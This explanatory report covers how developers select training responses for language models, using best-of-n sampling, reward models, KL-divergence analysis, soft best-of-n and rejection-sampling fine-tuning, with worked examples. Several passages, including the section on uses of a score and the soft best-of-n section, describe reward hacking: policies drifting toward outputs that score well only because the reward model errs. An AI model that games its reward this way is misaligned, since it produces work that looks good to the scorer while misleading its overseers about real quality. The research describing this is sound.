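# Choosing training responses for language models with reward models and with BLEU and ROUGE

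## Where response selection fits in training a language model

Response selection is a step in training a language model. Developers have the model generate several answers, called candidate responses, to the same prompt and score each one automatically. They then train the model further to imitate the highest-scoring candidates, which are called target responses.

The score can come from a reward model or from BLEU or ROUGE. A reward model is a language model adapted to output a single number for a response after training on people's choices between pairs of responses. BLEU and ROUGE are formulas from research on machine translation and summarisation. They count the words and word sequences that a response shares with a reference response, which is an answer by a person or a stronger model that developers treat as the standard. A reward model is expensive to build and BLEU costs almost nothing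 to run, so it matters in practice how much worse the responses are when developers select them with BLEU.

### The order of training

Training a language model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The pretrained model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a pretrained model given "What is the capital of France?" continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

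Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect prompts with target responses and adjust the model's weights to make each target more probable. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of this later training, gives the standard notation. The model is a policy π, which assigns to every prompt x a probability distribution over responses y, and fine-tuning maximises the sum of log π(y | x) over the pairs in the dataset. Since the model generates one token at a time, π(y | x) is the product of the token probabilities. A three-token response whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36, and training pushes up all three factors. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that developers exclude the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to write responses rather than prompts.

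That objective does not depend on who wrote y. The model's own response can serve as a target just as well as one by a paid writer if it is good enough, which is why selection is useful for training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, still calls the stage "supervised finetuning" although many of the targets are model-generated.

OpenAI's training recipe for InstructGPT, which later recipes build on, had no response selection step. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts, then training a reward model on responses to 33,000 prompts, then reinforcement learning against that reward model on 31,000 more. During this last stage, the model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Meta added selection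 between these stages. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the early rounds of preference training used only fine-tuning on the highest-scoring candidates, and Meta later added reinforcement learning. For Llama 3, Meta used the reward model to select responses for supervised fine-tuning, combined them with other data, and replaced reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

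Selection is therefore common before reinforcement learning, but Lambert notes in *Rejection Sampling* that developers also apply it afterward, and calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. The Chinese company DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on its R1 reasoning model almost to convergence, built a fine-tuning set of roughly 800,000 examples with selected outputs from that model, and then ran another round of reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents in the physical world, follows the same pattern with four candidates per query.

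Many of these newer pipelines select responses with automatic checks instead of a reward model or an overlap metric. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* keeps a candidate only if its final answer passes such a check. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes discarding every run whose code fails the tests as standard practice for programming agents. These checks are hard to beat where they exist, but there are none for a summary, a letter or a piece of advice, so developers still have to score the quality of those responses another way.

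### Why candidates for one prompt differ

At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is proportional to exp(logit_i / T), where T is the temperature. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
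| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

As T approaches zero, the model always takes token A, so ten runs on one prompt give the same response. Above zero, the choice of token is random. A different token early on changes the logits for every token after it, so two candidates can diverge in the first sentence and end up with different facts, lengths or answers.

A selector can help only if the candidates differ. If a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, at least one of four independent candidates is correct with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. A perfect selector would therefore raise accuracy on that question from 30% to 76%, while a random one would leave it at 30%. How much of that gap a real scorer recovers depends on how well it distinguishes correct candidates from incorrect ones.

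*Llama 2* measured this gap in units of reward by drawing up to 100 candidates per training prompt and plotting the highest and median scores. As the number of candidates grew, the highest score kept rising while the median stayed flat. The paper treats the distance between the two curves as the potential gain from fine-tuning on the best response. This gain is measured by the reward model, so it overstates the gain in quality wherever the reward model is wrong. Raising the sampling temperature gives more varied candidates, but past some point the extra variety is mostly bad text. For a Llama 2 model that had already been through preference training, the best temperature for 10 to 100 candidates was between 1.2 and 1.3, but it shifted during training, so the researchers had to readjust it.

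### How a reward model learns from pairs

People are poor at giving a response an absolute mark and better at saying which of two they prefer. Reward models are trained on these comparisons. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave 6 to 36 pairs.

OpenAI took its fine-tuned model, removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, and trained the network to output one number r(x, y) for a prompt x and response y. To connect these numbers with choices, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. With strengths written as exp(r), the share simplifies to

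P(preferred beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs,

loss = −log sigmoid(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response in a pair a score of 1.3 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 0.8, the sigmoid of 0.8 gives a probability of 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the difference would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore affect its weights more than pairs it ranks correctly.

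Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.3 and 5.5, but the difference is still 0.8, so the loss does not change. The loss depends only on differences between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so it leaves the overall level for each prompt undetermined. OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0. The undetermined level is mostly harmless for selection, because picking the best of several candidates for one prompt uses only the differences. But a score of 2.1 on one prompt and 1.4 on another does not show that the first response is better. Scores may still be roughly comparable across prompts in practice, though the training loss does not guarantee it. The *Llama 2* team had three annotators rate answers on a seven-point scale and found that the reward models' scores followed those ratings well overall.

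Reward models learn from human choices, which are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so a scorer that matches individual people's choices about three times in four agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other. Accuracy also depends heavily on how much the two responses differ in quality. On Meta's own test pairs, the Llama 2 helpfulness reward model scored the preferred response higher 80.7% of the time when annotators had called it significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. Candidates from a single model are often close in quality, but picking the worse of two nearly equal responses does little harm.

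### What an overlap metric needs instead

Once trained, a reward model needs only the prompt and the response to compute a score. All the human input comes from the preference data used to train it, so it can score responses to prompts that nobody has answered well. BLEU and ROUGE have no parameters to train and need no preference data, but they need a reference response for every prompt. Their calculation doesn't use the prompt, so the score reflects the request only through the reference.

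In *BLEUBERI*, a study of BLEU as a training signal, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report that scoring with BLEU can be up to 48 times faster than scoring with a reward model of 8 billion parameters. They argue that collecting references, from existing datasets or from a strong language model, is generally cheaper than gathering human preferences and training a large reward model, but concede that good references for complex, open-ended tasks can cost more than preference judgements. The comparison also changes if someone else has already paid for the reward model, as with the ready-made ones that Chang and colleagues used.

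A developer who has a reference response can also train on it directly, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. An overlap metric is useful only when the developer has some reason to prefer training on the model's own wording, or wants to use the score as a reward.

### Reinforcement learning and distance from the old policy

Both fine-tuning on selected responses and reinforcement learning move the policy away from where it started, and developers measure the distance with KL divergence. To estimate it, they draw many responses from the new policy, divide each response's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and average the logarithms of these ratios. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the old policy gave two possible responses 50% each and the new one gives them 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5),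 or about 0.37. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the old and new policies in this example gives 0.51.

Reinforcement learning against a reward model usually maximises the average score minus a constant times the KL divergence from the starting policy. *Llama 2* used a constant of 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, and found that the penalty stabilised training and reduced cases where the reward model's scores rise while human ratings stay low.

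Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of two algorithms that recur in the evidence. It makes a sampled token more probable when the response was better than a second network had predicted, and less probable when it was worse. It also clips the objective, so a single update gains nothing by moving a token's probability far from its value under the policy that generated the sample.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps PPO's clipping but drops its second network. Instead, it samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

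### Three uses of a score

The same score can be used to choose what a user sees. In best-of-n sampling at the time of use, the system samples n candidates and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model's weights. Lambert notes that related techniques are often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat products. The score can also be used to choose what the model trains on. The highest-scoring candidate then becomes a target response, which affects how the model later answers other prompts. The score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the update depends on the size of the score as well as the ranking, and makes low-scoring candidates less probable rather than only discarding them.

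From here on, this report deals mainly with choosing what to train on, and it uses evidence from the other two uses where it bears on that choice. That evidence needs some care because a scorer's mistakes have different effects in each use. A bad pick shown to a user spoils one answer. In a fine-tuning set of many thous ​and picks, random mistakes partly cancel out, but the model learns consistent ones, such as favouring long answers. Mistakes do the most damage in reinforcement learning, because the policy keeps generating new responses and moving towards whatever scores well, including responses that score well only because the scorer is wrong.

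## Best-of-n sampling with a reward model

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates, is the simplest way to select a response with a reward model. The system draws the candidates independently from the policy π and breaks ties at random. With n = 1, this is ordinary sampling.

The method needs no training and no access to the model's weights, so it is easy to add to an existing system. *Best of N sampling*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's TRL training library, describes a ready-made sampler. It draws four candidates by default and can return the top two or more instead of one.

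Best-of-n can also compete with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) cites WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web to answer questions. Picking the best of 64 candidates outperformed the model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, and even picking the best of four significantly increased human preference for the answers. Part of the advantage may come from browsing, since 64 attempts visit many more websites than one.

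### The distribution of the pick

Best-of-n responses follow a new distribution, so the method amounts to a new policy. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives an exact formula for this policy when scores are continuous, so ties never occur.

Let F(y) be the share of the original policy's responses to the prompt that score lower than y. A response with F = 0.9 beats 90% of what the model would write. For y to be the pick, one of the n draws has to be y and the other n − 1 all have to score lower. There are n possibilities for which draw is y, that draw has density π(y | x), and each of the others scores lower with probability F(y). The product is

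density of the pick = n · F(y)^(n−1) · π(y | x).

With n = 4, a response with the median reward becomes half as likely as before (4 × 0.5³), one at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely, and one at the top becomes four times as likely. Every response below the 63rd percentile becomes less likely. With n = 64, that threshold rises to the 94th percentile.

Best-of-n sampling makes a response at most n times as likely. A response that the model would write once in a million attempts appears at most 64 times in a million under best-of-64, however high its score. Best-of-n can make good responses common only if the model already writes them now and then.

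The score enters the density only through F, which depends on the ranking. Any increasing transformation of the scores therefore leaves the selected response unchanged. For example, candidates with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1 give the same result as candidates with scores of 2, 5 and 400. This suits reward models, because the preference data used to train them are only rankings. A developer can also replace the reward model with BLEU or any other scorer without rescaling the scores.

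Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that a measure of a reward model's accuracy should also depend only on how the reward model ranks responses. Squared error doesn't meet this requirement, because doubling every score changes the error but not which response is picked. They instead draw two responses from the language model and measure how often the reward model's ranking of the two differs from their ranking by true quality.

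### Win rate, KL divergence and cost

The win rate is the probability that the pick scores higher than one ordinary sample for the same prompt. If we draw n + 1 responses, give n of them to best-of-n and keep the last as the ordinary sample, each response is equally likely to score highest. The ordinary sample therefore scores highest with probability 1/(n + 1), and the pick wins with probability n/(n + 1).

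The KL divergence from the original policy is the average logarithm of the factor n · F^(n−1), taken over the picks. That is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log F. For ordinary samples F is uniform between 0 and 1, so for the pick it is the largest of n uniform numbers, and the average logarithm of that maximum is −1/n. This gives the usual formula,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The last column of the following table assumes that the scores of a model's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, and gives the expected score of the pick in standard deviations above the average.

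| n | Win rate | KL (nats) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 | 2.34 |

Computation grows linearly with n, because the system generates and scores n responses for every one it keeps, while the gain from each extra response shrinks quickly. Going from 1 to 4 responses adds about 0.34 standard deviations per extra response. From 4 to 16, each extra response adds 0.06, and from 16 to 64 it adds 0.012. A developer with 10,000 training prompts would generate 640,000 responses at n = 64 to keep 10,000. For training data, this computation is done once, whereas a system that selects responses at the time of use repeats it for every request.

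KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, which limits how far best-of-n can move a policy. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates per prompt to reach the same divergence.

The figures in the table measure the reward model's own score. If the score and true quality are both normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the chosen response gains half as much in quality as in score, or about 0.88 standard deviations instead of 1.77 at n = 16. Real reward models can do worse. At large n, true quality may decline while the score keeps rising, as *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) found for accuracy on school mathematics problems. Developers therefore can't choose n from the score alone.

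OpenAI describes a way to estimate true quality at many values of n from one batch of samples, without drawing fresh samples for each value. People rate the quality of N candidates for a prompt, and the developer sorts the candidates by reward-model score. The estimate for best-of-n is a weighted average of the ratings, where a candidate's weight is the share of all n-member subsets of the batch in which it has the highest reward-model score. With five candidates and n = 2, there are ten pairs. The top candidate has the highest score in four of them, the next in three, then two, one and none, so the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The same five ratings also give estimates for n = 3 and n = 4.

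### Where the KL formula fails

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that scores are continuous, so no two draws are ever the same response. But a language model chooses from a finite set of responses and can easily write "Paris." in several draws.

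For a finite set in which every response has a different score, the exact probability of picking y is the probability that all n draws score at most as high as y, minus the probability that all n score strictly lower. Take a model with only two responses, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-n returns the bad one only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2^n. The true KL divergence is then

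KL = log 2 − h(1/2^n),

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the binary entropy. At n = 4 this is 0.46, against 0.64 from the formula. At n = 64 it is 0.69, or practically log 2, against 3.17. Once the model has produced its best response, more draws change nothing, but the formula keeps growing without limit.

The win rate is also below n/(n + 1), which Beirami and colleagues show is an upper bound. In the two-response example, it levels off at 0.75 as n grows, because half of all ordinary samples are the same good response and a tie counts as half a win.

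This matters more when draws repeat often. Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the error at n = 16 is below 0.0005 nats. If the highest-scoring response has probability ε and nε is large, the error is at least about log(nε) − 1, which grows with n. The formula is therefore nearly exact for a long essay, where two draws are almost never identical, but poor for a short factual answer.

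They also propose an estimator that works in both cases. It needs only n and the probability ε that the original policy gave to the response that best-of-n picked, which the system can compute from the token probabilities. Write q = (1 − ε)^n for the probability that n draws all miss that response. The estimate is

q · [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/ε).

If ε is tiny, q is close to 1 and the estimate reduces to the usual formula. If nε is large, q is close to 0 and the estimate approaches log(1/ε), which doesn't depend on n. In the two-response example with n = 4, the estimate is 0.50, which is closer to the true value of 0.46 than the usual formula's 0.64.

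The estimate never exceeds the value given by the usual formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average never falls below the true KL divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated numerical cases. A single estimate can be far off when it depends on whether a rare, high-scoring response turns up among the draws, so it's better to average over several picks.

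They also tried the estimator on Google's Gemma 9B model with prompts they describe as cherry-picked. For "What is the capital of France?", the usual formula was loose at around n = 20, while the estimator stayed close to a tighter theoretical bound. The example illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is across real prompts.

Published comparisons often plot reward or win rate against KL divergence from the original policy. Those that used the formula overestimated this divergence for best-of-n, so its true trade-off is at least as good as they show.

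### Comparison with the best possible trade-off

The exact solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β is the exponentially tilted policy. This policy multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that no other policy reaches as high an average reward at the same KL divergence. Sampling directly from the tilted policy is impractical because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible response, but the policy is a useful benchmark for best-of-n.

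In a small example, three responses have probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, as in Beirami and colleagues, and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Tilted, β ≈ 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 1.37 | 0.45 |

The tilted policy and best-of-4 assign quite different probabilities to the responses. The tilted policy returns both the best and the worst response more often, but the average rewards are close, and best-of-4 achieves 94% of the possible gain.

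The comparison is similar for normally distributed scores. Tilting gives the maximum increase in the average score, √(2 · KL) standard deviations. At the KL values for n = 4, 16 and 64, this is 1.13, 1.92 and 2.52 standard deviations. Best-of-n raises the average by 1.03, 1.77 and 2.34, which is 91% to 93% of the maximum. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the square root of the KL divergence limits the gain whenever the scores have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

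Best-of-n is even closer to optimal if the goal is win rate instead of average reward. Gui and colleagues show that the policy with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence is also a tilted policy, but with the percentile F in place of the reward. Best-of-n's win rate is always less than one percentage point below this optimum. The gap is widest at n = 2, where the optimum is 67.6% and best-of-2 reaches 66.7%.

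Best-of-n can achieve a lower average reward than the tilted policy at the same KL divergence, because it uses only the ranking of the responses and not the size of their rewards. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, a 2025 paper, plots a case with three responses of probability 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The tilted policy puts much more weight on the rarest response because its reward is so much higher, while best-of-n uses only the fact that it ranks first. Best-of-4 achieves only about two thirds of the tilted policy's gain at the same KL divergence, and in the paper's plot plain best-of-n comes close to the optimum only at around n = 50.

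Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, work out when the two policies are identical. One multiplies probabilities by a constant times F^(n−1) and the other by a constant times exp(r/β), so they match exactly when

r = b + β(n − 1) log F

for some constant b. Under this condition the reward rises steeply among the worst responses and flattens out towards the best. Nothing in the training of a reward model makes its scores follow this curve, so exact equality is a special case.

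Yang and colleagues give a more general result for long responses, assuming that the model draws every token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. They show that when n is the exponential of the allowed KL divergence, the per-token divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy shrinks to zero as responses get longer. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend this to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, which are closer to real language models.

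However, the n in these theorems is far larger than anyone uses. If the policy may move by 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token response requires e¹⁰, or about 22,000, candidates. The numerical checks by Yang and colleagues are more relevant to practical values of n. With random probabilities and rewards over more than 1,000 possible responses, the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilted policy stayed below 0.01 for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible responses, it could be larger but stayed below 0.5.

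In experiments, best-of-n has often given a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the optimality of the tilted policy, because a training run only approximates that policy. Best-of-n needs no estimate of the KL divergence and has no optimiser that could exploit errors in such an estimate, which Gui and colleagues count as a practical advantage.

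Huang and colleagues earlier found best-of-n suboptimal when the reward model is imperfect. They measured success by expected true reward and the reward model's error by squared error. Sriraman and Block instead measure success by win rate and the reward model's error by pairwise disagreement, and prove that best-of-n is then optimal if the developer tunes n. Win rate seems the more natural measure for open-ended responses, where the only evidence of quality is which of two responses people prefer.

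### Sampling until a response is good enough

Another selection rule is to keep drawing responses until one reaches a fixed score. Beirami and colleagues analyse this method, which they call rewind-and-repeat. If a share w of the model's responses reach the threshold, the method needs 1/w draws on average. Its win rate against the original model is 1 − w/2, and its KL divergence from that model is log(1/w) nats.

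If a quarter of responses reach the threshold, the threshold rule takes four draws on average and wins 87.5% of comparisons, against 80% for best-of-4. But its KL divergence from the original policy is 1.39 nats, against 0.64 for best-of-4. Matching the 80% win rate takes only 2.5 draws on average, with a KL divergence of 0.92 nats. So for the same win rate, the threshold rule takes less computation than best-of-n but changes the model more. It also relies on the absolute level of a score, which preference training doesn't determine for each prompt, so the same threshold may be strict for one question and lenient for another.

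### Soft best-of-n

Best-of-n offers only one control, the number of candidates, and always takes the top score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) adds a temperature λ. The system draws and scores n candidates as before, but then picks one at random, choosing candidate i with probability

exp(r_i/λ) / (exp(r_1/λ) + … + exp(r_n/λ)).

This is the same calculation that turns a language model's logits into token probabilities, applied to whole responses. Four candidates with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 have the following probabilities.

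| λ | Score 0.2 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

As λ approaches zero, the method becomes plain best-of-n. As λ grows, the choice becomes uniform, which is the same as sampling once from the original policy. With n = 2, λ = 1 and a Bradley-Terry reward model, the method chooses each candidate exactly as often as the reward model predicts that people would prefer it.

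Soft best-of-n depends on the size of the scores as well as their order, so multiplying every score by ten changes its behaviour unless the developer also multiplies λ by ten. In return, it approximates the tilted policy. For a fixed λ, its distribution approaches the tilted policy with β = λ as n grows. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most

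(1/n) · sinh²(1/(2λ)),

where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^−z)/2. This is the O(1/n) result: doubling the number of candidates halves the bound. The paper also proves that no faster rate is possible in general, and that the relative shortfall in expected reward shrinks at the same rate.

The constant in the bound matters as much as the rate. At λ = 0.5, sinh²(1) is 1.38, so the bound is 0.09 nats with 16 candidates and 0.02 with 64. At λ = 0.1, sinh²(5) is about 5,500, so the bound with 64 candidates is 86 nats, too large to be useful. The guarantee is weakest at low temperatures, where soft best-of-n is most like plain best-of-n. A low temperature puts most of the tilted policy's probability on the highest-scoring responses, which the system can return only if it has drawn them.

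For the same set of candidates, soft selection never has a higher expected score than taking the maximum. Its advantage is a higher reward for a given KL divergence, though it may need more candidates to achieve this.

Both versions have difficulty with long responses. The paper considers a reward between 0 and 1 that averages over m independent tokens. Such averages vary little when m is large, so finding a response with a reward g above the mean takes on the order of e^(2mg²) candidates, or about 3,000 for 400 tokens and a gain of 0.1. Selecting at every token would avoid this exponential growth but would require a score at every step. As the paper acknowledges, tokens in real text are not independent and rewards do not simply add up, so the estimate illustrates a tendency and does not predict the number of candidates actual models would need.

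The paper leaves tests on real generative models to future work. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried soft selection with 75 candidates on models that control robots from images and instructions. Without selection, the model completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings added about 8 to 9 percentage points. Very soft selection lost most of that gain, and very sharp selection favored candidates whose scores were too high. No single temperature was best on both safety and task completion for every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

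## Fine-tuning on the selected responses before reinforcement learning

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, developers run best-of-n on a set of training prompts and fine-tune the model on the selected responses. The aim is for a single response from the fine-tuned model to resemble one that best-of-n would select from the original model.

Lambert points out that the method has no standard implementation. One recipe with published settings is RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning). Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) tested it on LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model with 7 billion parameters, using Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers.

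### The procedure step by step

Developers first choose prompts. The simplest option is to reuse all the prompts from supervised fine-tuning, but Lambert warns that this can cause some overfitting. Dong and colleagues started with the 112,000 training prompts in their dataset, dropped those longer than 256 tokens, and drew 2,048 of the remaining 82,147 for each round.

The current model then writes several candidates for each prompt. Dong and colleagues tried 8, 16 and 32, with a limit of 128 tokens per response and temperatures from 0.7 to 1. With 32 candidates, one round produces 65,536 responses. They suggest reading the responses selected from the initial model and using the highest temperature that still gives sensible text. A higher temperature lowers the best candidate's score somewhat, but a developer can offset this by drawing more candidates.

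The reward model scores all the candidates. Generation, scoring and fine-tuning are separate steps, so only one model has to be in memory at a time. PPO usually needs four: the policy, a frozen copy for the KL penalty, the reward model and the network that predicts rewards. A developer with limited hardware can therefore use a larger reward model than with PPO. On Dong and colleagues' eight graphics cards, PPO ran out of memory with a reward model of 7 billion parameters.

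After scoring the candidates, developers usually keep the highest-scoring one for each prompt. If they keep several, they may also remove duplicates, because a prompt with five near-identical responses counts five times in the training loss.

The last step is supervised fine-tuning on the selected prompt-response pairs. Dong and colleagues made two passes over the 2,048 pairs, then used the updated model to generate candidates for the next 2,048 prompts. They repeated this until the reward stopped rising, which took 10 to 12 rounds with 16 or 32 candidates per prompt and 15 to 18 rounds with 8. A 12-round run with 32 candidates per prompt generates about 786,000 responses and trains on about 25,000 of them.

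Training on random responses from the model provides a baseline for checking whether the scorer helps. At temperature 1, the gradient of log π(y | x) averages to zero over the model's own responses, so this training initially doesn't push the weights in any consistent direction. Lambert's companion code makes the comparison by training one copy of a model on the highest-scoring candidates and another on random ones, using school math problems with known answers. If the first copy is no more accurate than the second, either the reward model can't distinguish good candidates from bad ones or the candidates don't differ enough.

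### Selecting within a prompt or across prompts

Suppose a reward model gives the following scores to four candidates for each of four prompts, and the developer wants four training examples.

| Prompt | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of Australia | 2.1 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Write a letter of complaint | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Summarise a news article | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.2 |
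| Explain a difficult proof | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.0 | −1.1 |

Taking the best response per prompt selects the scores 2.3, 1.6, 1.4 and −0.6, one from each row. Taking the four highest scores overall selects 2.3, 2.1, 1.6 and 1.4, which includes two responses about the capital of Australia and none for the proof. Over thousands of prompts, the second rule fills the training set with easy requests and leaves out those where the model most needs to improve.

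The low scores in the last row may not mean that the explanations are bad. A reward model that gave every explanation of the proof 3 points more would fit people's choices equally well, because the fit depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. The last row would then be 1.6, 2.4, 1.0 and 1.9. The best response to each prompt would stay the same, but the four highest scores overall would be 2.4, 2.3, 2.1 and 1.9, so selecting those four responses would leave out the letter and the summary instead of the proof.

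Dong and colleagues ranked responses within each prompt for this reason. They note that when scores are comparable across prompts, ranking across prompts uses samples more efficiently, because the model can generate a single response to each of many prompts and only the top-scoring share is kept.

Selecting the top-ranked responses for each prompt keeps some even when all the candidates are bad, so the model may learn to imitate errors such as a wrong explanation of a proof. A minimum score would prevent this, but the minimum must represent the same quality on every prompt.

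In *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) construct such a zero point for a model that recommends products. The model reads a customer's history, writes its reasoning and names the next product. For each history, a teacher model writes several candidate reasoning texts. Each text's score is the log-probability of the product the customer chose next, given the text, minus the product's log-probability without the text. If the reasoning raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.05, the score is log 2.5, or 0.92. Zhu and colleagues keep the highest-scoring text only if its score is above zero, which means that the text made the customer's choice more likely.

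Most of the reported benefit came from ranking the candidates, and much less from rejecting those scoring below zero. The method depends on knowing the right answer, so it doesn't apply directly to tasks like writing letters or giving advice.

### What repeated rounds achieve

If fine-tuning reproduced the best-of-n distribution exactly, a second round of selection would pick the best of n responses that were each already the best of n, which is the same as best-of-n². After t rounds, the policy would match best-of-n^t. Five rounds with four candidates each would be equivalent to choosing the best of 1,024 responses from the original policy.

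In practice, fine-tuning falls far short of this. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the starting model had an average reward of 0.77. Picking the best of eight responses from an early model at temperature 0.85 raised the average to 2.91. After all the rounds of training with eight candidates, a single response from the final model averaged 2.18. Training therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain that best-of-8 gave at the start. The reward from best-of-8 also kept rising as the model was trained, so a developer can combine best-of-8 with training.

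At the same temperature, using more candidates raised the final reward slightly, from 2.18 with 8 candidates to 2.25 with 16 and 2.33 with 32. Training at temperature 1 took 5, 6 and 7 hours respectively. Training time grew more slowly than the number of candidates because runs with more candidates converged in fewer rounds.

With 32 candidates at temperature 1, RAFT also reached a higher reward than PPO, at 2.29 against 2.08 for the PPO model that Dong and colleagues used as their main baseline. A PPO run with a weaker KL penalty reached 2.16 but became worse at predicting the responses that people had preferred in the dataset. Human ratings are better evidence than these rewards, because Dong and colleagues also used the reward model to choose RAFT's training data. Across 100 test prompts, people preferred RAFT to the main PPO baseline 66 times, preferred PPO 14 times and called 20 ties.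 RAFT's lead over the PPO run with the weaker penalty was smaller, with 44 wins, 32 losses and 24 ties.

The comparison wasn't entirely even. To save memory, the PPO runs trained only a small set of added weights, while RAFT updated all of the model's weights. RAFT's responses were also about 22% longer than those of the main PPO baseline, which may have influenced the raters. The results show that selection can compete with a modest PPO setup, but a laboratory with more resources might get a different result.

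### Llama 2 and the loss of skills between rounds

Meta used this method at a much larger scale for the chat version of Llama 2. The company trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, as new batches of human preference data arrived. In each round, the most recent model generated the candidates and the best available reward model scored them. According to *Llama 2*, Meta added PPO only after the fourth version, applying it to the fine-tuned checkpoint before sampling again.

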